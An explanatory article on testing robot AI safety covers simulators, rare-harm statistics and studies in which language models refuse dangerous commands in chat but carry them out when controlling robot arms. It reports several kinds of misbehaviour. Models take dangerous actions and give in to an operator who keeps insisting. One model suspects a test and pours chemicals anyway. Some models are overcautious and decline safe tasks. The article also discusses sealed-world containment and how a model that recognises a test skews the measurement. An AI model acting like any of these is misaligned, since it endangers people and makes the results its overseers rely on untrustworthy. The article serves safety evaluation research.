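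The judge also scored too high, by roughly one point on average in about 100 videos that people scored as well. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

Jeon and colleagues also redrew the starting images as mine tunnels, spacecraft and disaster sites. The scores still correlated with the leaderboard at 0.970. But nobody had tested the robots in a mine or a spacecraft, so this only shows that the ranking stayed much the same when the images changed.

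A simulator could be more useful for safety if it identified the conditions in which a policy fails. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), the company World Labs says its simulated tests predict both the relative performance of policies on hardware and these "failure regions". World Labs describes the results as early, and it is assessing technology that it is developing itself.

### Why a good average says little about rare harm

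A success rate doesn't separate harmful attempts from harmless ones. If the task is to put a cup in a bowl, dropping the cup and breaking someone's wrist both count as failures, and an attempt may count as a success even if the robot knocked someone over on the way. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time, but one hits a bystander in one attempt out of 1,000. A simulator could predict both success rates perfectly without showing which policy is dangerous.

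Testers would have to count the harmful events themselves, which takes many trials if the events are rare. The rule that n harmless trials limit the rate of harm to about 3/n, at 95% confidence, comes from finding the chance of harm per trial, p, that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%. After 25, the number of attempts per task in SimFoundry, it could be 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without harm, or about 47,000 if one of them is harmful.

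Even a robot that causes harm in 1 in 10,000 tasks is not especially safe. A fleet of such robots that performs 1,000 tasks a day in total would cause harm about once every ten days.

One physical robot would need 1,000 hours to run 30,000 two-minute trials. At the speed Jeon and colleagues report, a world model could generate the same number in about 700 hours on one chip, or in about a day on 30 chips. This makes simulation attractive for studying rare harm, but researchers can't use the extra trials to find harm caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusually slippery floor.

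The grader adds a further error. If it overlooks a fraction m of harmful events, the limit after n apparently clean trials becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − m))

A grader that misses half of them therefore doubles the number of trials required.

Testers can save effort by searching for dangerous situations instead of sampling ordinary ones. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes automated "red-teaming", in which software searches for situations that make the robot's models behave unsafely. This may find a rare failure much sooner than random trials would, but it can't be used to estimate how often the failure will occur in normal use, because the situations are deliberately unusual.

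### Asking a model what a robot should do

Some harmful behaviour, such as obeying a dangerous instruction, is common enough to measure in tens of trials. Many robots now take their plans from a language model, and the easiest test is to describe a situation to that model in writing and ask what the robot should do.

Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models in this way. They looked for discrimination in tasks such as deciding how close to stand to a person, which facial expression to show and whom to rescue. They also gave the models harmful instructions, some based on FBI reports about stalking and hidden cameras.

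King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model showed discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

"At least one" is a demanding standard, and the result depends on how many harmful commands a model receives. A model that approves 5% of them has a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20. The finding shows that none of the models was safe enough to control a robot without other safeguards, but not how often a robot would do harm.

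Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark also relies on questions, in text and images, some of them drawn from hospital injury reports. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgments of what is safe (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) tried to improve these answers by adding a "constitution", a list of written rules for safe behaviour, to the prompt. When software revised one of these lists, agreement with people rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. They also note that other researchers have bypassed the safeguards of commercial robots that run on language models.

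The *Gemini Robotics* report took the ASIMOV results as some initial assurance that the safety standards of Google's other models also apply to its robot models. This assumes that a model that can recognise a dangerous action will decline to perform it. Experiments in 2026 tested that assumption directly.

### The same instructions with a real arm

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave language models dangerous instructions involving objects such as a burner, a toaster, a brick and a doll. Some models only had to answer in text, while others controlled a simulated robot. For six of the models, the researchers repeated the test on a physical robot:

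| Setting | Share of instructions refused |
|---|---|
| Text | 72% |
| Simulated robot | 19% |
| Physical robot (612 trials) | 18% |

The simulated results also matched the physical ones for each model, whereas text results predicted physical behaviour very poorly. In text, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but the two models refused in none of their 201 trials on the physical robot.

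Missing information does not explain the difference, because models given the same list of objects in both settings refused the brick instruction in 68 of 70 text answers and in none of the trials of one robot-control version. The doll request showed the reverse pattern. Two Claude models never refused it when a user made it in text, but it drew the most refusals when models controlled a robot.

This is the best available evidence that simulation can predict harmful behaviour on hardware, but it covers a part of the behaviour that is relatively easy to simulate. A model can accept or refuse an instruction before the robot touches anything, so errors in simulated friction or contact hardly matter. The experiment doesn't show that simulation predicts what happens after a robot obeys, such as whether a fire starts or how badly someone is hurt.

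Two smaller studies had similar results. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested only one model on one robot, and found that the model could recognise a hazard when asked about it but still go ahead when controlling the robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models on a two-armed robot, using four of Sun and colleagues' instructions. Apart from the doll instruction, no model refused any of them more than 5% of the time.

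Policies that output movements directly can have the same problem for a different reason. *HazardArena* (2026) fine-tuned π0 on safe tasks only, which taught it how to move objects but not when to stop. The policy then received dangerous instructions that called for similar movements, such as mixing cleaning products or putting something in an electrical outlet. On a physical arm, it completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks and 46% of the safe ones.

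Adding examples of refusal reduced dangerous completions to 0.4% without making the policy worse at the safe tasks. Both results followed the pattern the researchers had seen in simulation. The 0.4% represents two completions in 500 dangerous trials, so the true rate for the same instructions could still be about 1.3%. The researchers warn that a low completion rate doesn't prove the robot refused, because it may have attempted the dangerous task and failed.

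### When the danger is in the room

In those studies, the instruction itself called for something dangerous. People at home or at work are probably more likely to ask for something reasonable without noticing a hazard. Alt (2026) built 11 such tasks for *SayDo*. In one, a robot has to move a knife off a chopping board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. In another, it has to put samples, including a *Salmonella* culture, in a fridge meant for chemicals.

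Each task came in six versions, ranging from a written question to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. In every version, the model could find out about the hazard. Across six models, the share of episodes with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have had almost no warning. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every version, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%.

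In 73% of the episodes in which a model took a dangerous action, it had pointed out the danger first. When a model declined, a simulated operator insisted up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. The models then gave in in 10% of chat episodes and 22% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step, usually after the first reassurance.

The safest models were also the least useful. Even when the scene included a safe way to complete the task, the GPT models declined or asked a question in 84% of the step-by-step episodes. They also left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished.

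This trade-off may not hold generally. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models in simulation with harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. It found almost no relationship between how often a model accepted harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones.

GPT-6 Astra was among the safest models in Alt's *SayDo*, but in the physical tests in *Inspect Robots* it was one of six models that almost never refused instructions about the burner, toaster and brick. This is surprising because the danger in *Inspect Robots* was in the instruction, where it should be easier to spot than in the scene, where *SayDo* hid it. The difference may be due to how much the models reasoned or how the prompts were worded, but the published results aren't enough to tell. A model's safety on one set of tasks is therefore weak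 evidence about its safety on another, even when both involve controlling a robot.

A robot that accepts an instruction may also be too clumsy to carry it out, or may cause harm by accident. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested language models on practical tasks with a physical robot. The best models scored 40%, compared with 95% for people, and had most trouble with planning movements over several steps and with social understanding. Extra training in reasoning about physical situations did not help.

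Those scores are now out of date. In *Inspect Robots*, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on four handling tasks. As models become more capable, clumsiness will prevent less of the harm they attempt.

The tests differ in what they compared:

| What the test measured | Settings | Did the results agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and unlawful instructions | Text | No comparison |
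| Judgments of physical danger (ASIMOV) | Text and images | No comparison |
| Harmful instructions to a health attendant | Simulation | No comparison |
| Dangerous instructions to a language model | Text, simulation, physical robot | Simulation matched the robot; text did not |
| Dangerous versions of learned tasks | Simulation, physical robot | Same overall pattern |
| Hazards hidden in the scene | Text, images, simulation | Chat matched simulation for closed models only |
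| Competence at practical tasks | Physical robot | No comparison |

### Sealed worlds and models that recognise a test

All these tests used models that had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI and how people test it. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes a way to test agents that lack this knowledge. A simbox is a simulated world sealed off from information about ours. Developers would raise agents of roughly human-level intelligence there, in a society without computers. Because the agents would have no concept of an AI laboratory, they would have no reason to suspect that they were in one.

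The developers would then watch how the agents treated one another and keep only the designs that produced agents who cared about others. Cannell mainly argues that a safe test requires containment, which depends on what the agent knows. An agent that has never heard of the internet can't plan to escape through it. Developers should therefore test a design in a sealed world before giving an agent of that design access to human knowledge.

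The main objection is that developers don't build AI this way. They train their strongest models on enormous amounts of text, from which the models learn to write programs, persuade people and recognise tests. Much of the models' usefulness comes from that knowledge, so companies have a strong financial reason to include it. Cannell replied that the objection is a reason to withhold such knowledge from untested systems, and doesn't show that sealed tests would fail. He accepted that developers who took the safer approach might fall behind competitors. Since then, the leading companies have continued to train on human text and given their models control of computers.

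Even if companies adopted the proposal, an agent raised in a world without machines would be of little use in a factory, so developers would have to train a new agent of the same design on ordinary data. The sealed test would then have to predict the new agent's behaviour. Ranawaka and colleagues' results give a small reason to doubt that it could, because versions of π0.5 with the same design behaved very differently after training on different demonstrations.

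For models trained on human text, the practical question is how often they recognise a test and what they do then. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests, acts dangerously in a share v of those, and does so in a share u of the tests it takes to be real. The tester will measure

measured rate = s × v + (1 − s) × u

If s is small, the measured rate is close to u, the rate to expect when the model believes the situation is real. If s is 1, the test provides no information about u.

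Alt measured this recognition in simulated robot control by searching the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Such signs appeared in 19% of the episodes in which the model gave a single answer and 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step. Models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the images were not realistic. Alt had already put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one, because earlier versions of the tests had often aroused suspicion.

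DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted dangerously in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. If suspicion caused that whole difference and occurred in 6% of episodes, it would lower the measured rate by only about one percentage point. But the 6% figure could be too low, because the GPT models showed too little of their reasoning for Alt to judge, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

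Suspecting a test does not always make a model more careful, either. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that mixing two chemicals would release a poisonous gas and that it was probably in a simulation. It considered refusing, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. A reward-seeking model would reason in much the same way, but one episode can't show that DeepSeek generally seeks reward.

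There seems to be no comparable measurement from a physical robot. A model might be less likely to identify a test in a real room than in a simulated one, or it might learn to recognise laboratories and test equipment. Researchers could check whether a robot behaves differently when tested by hiding the same hazard in its normal day's work and in an obvious test. If the robot were more careful in the obvious test, its test results would overstate its safety.
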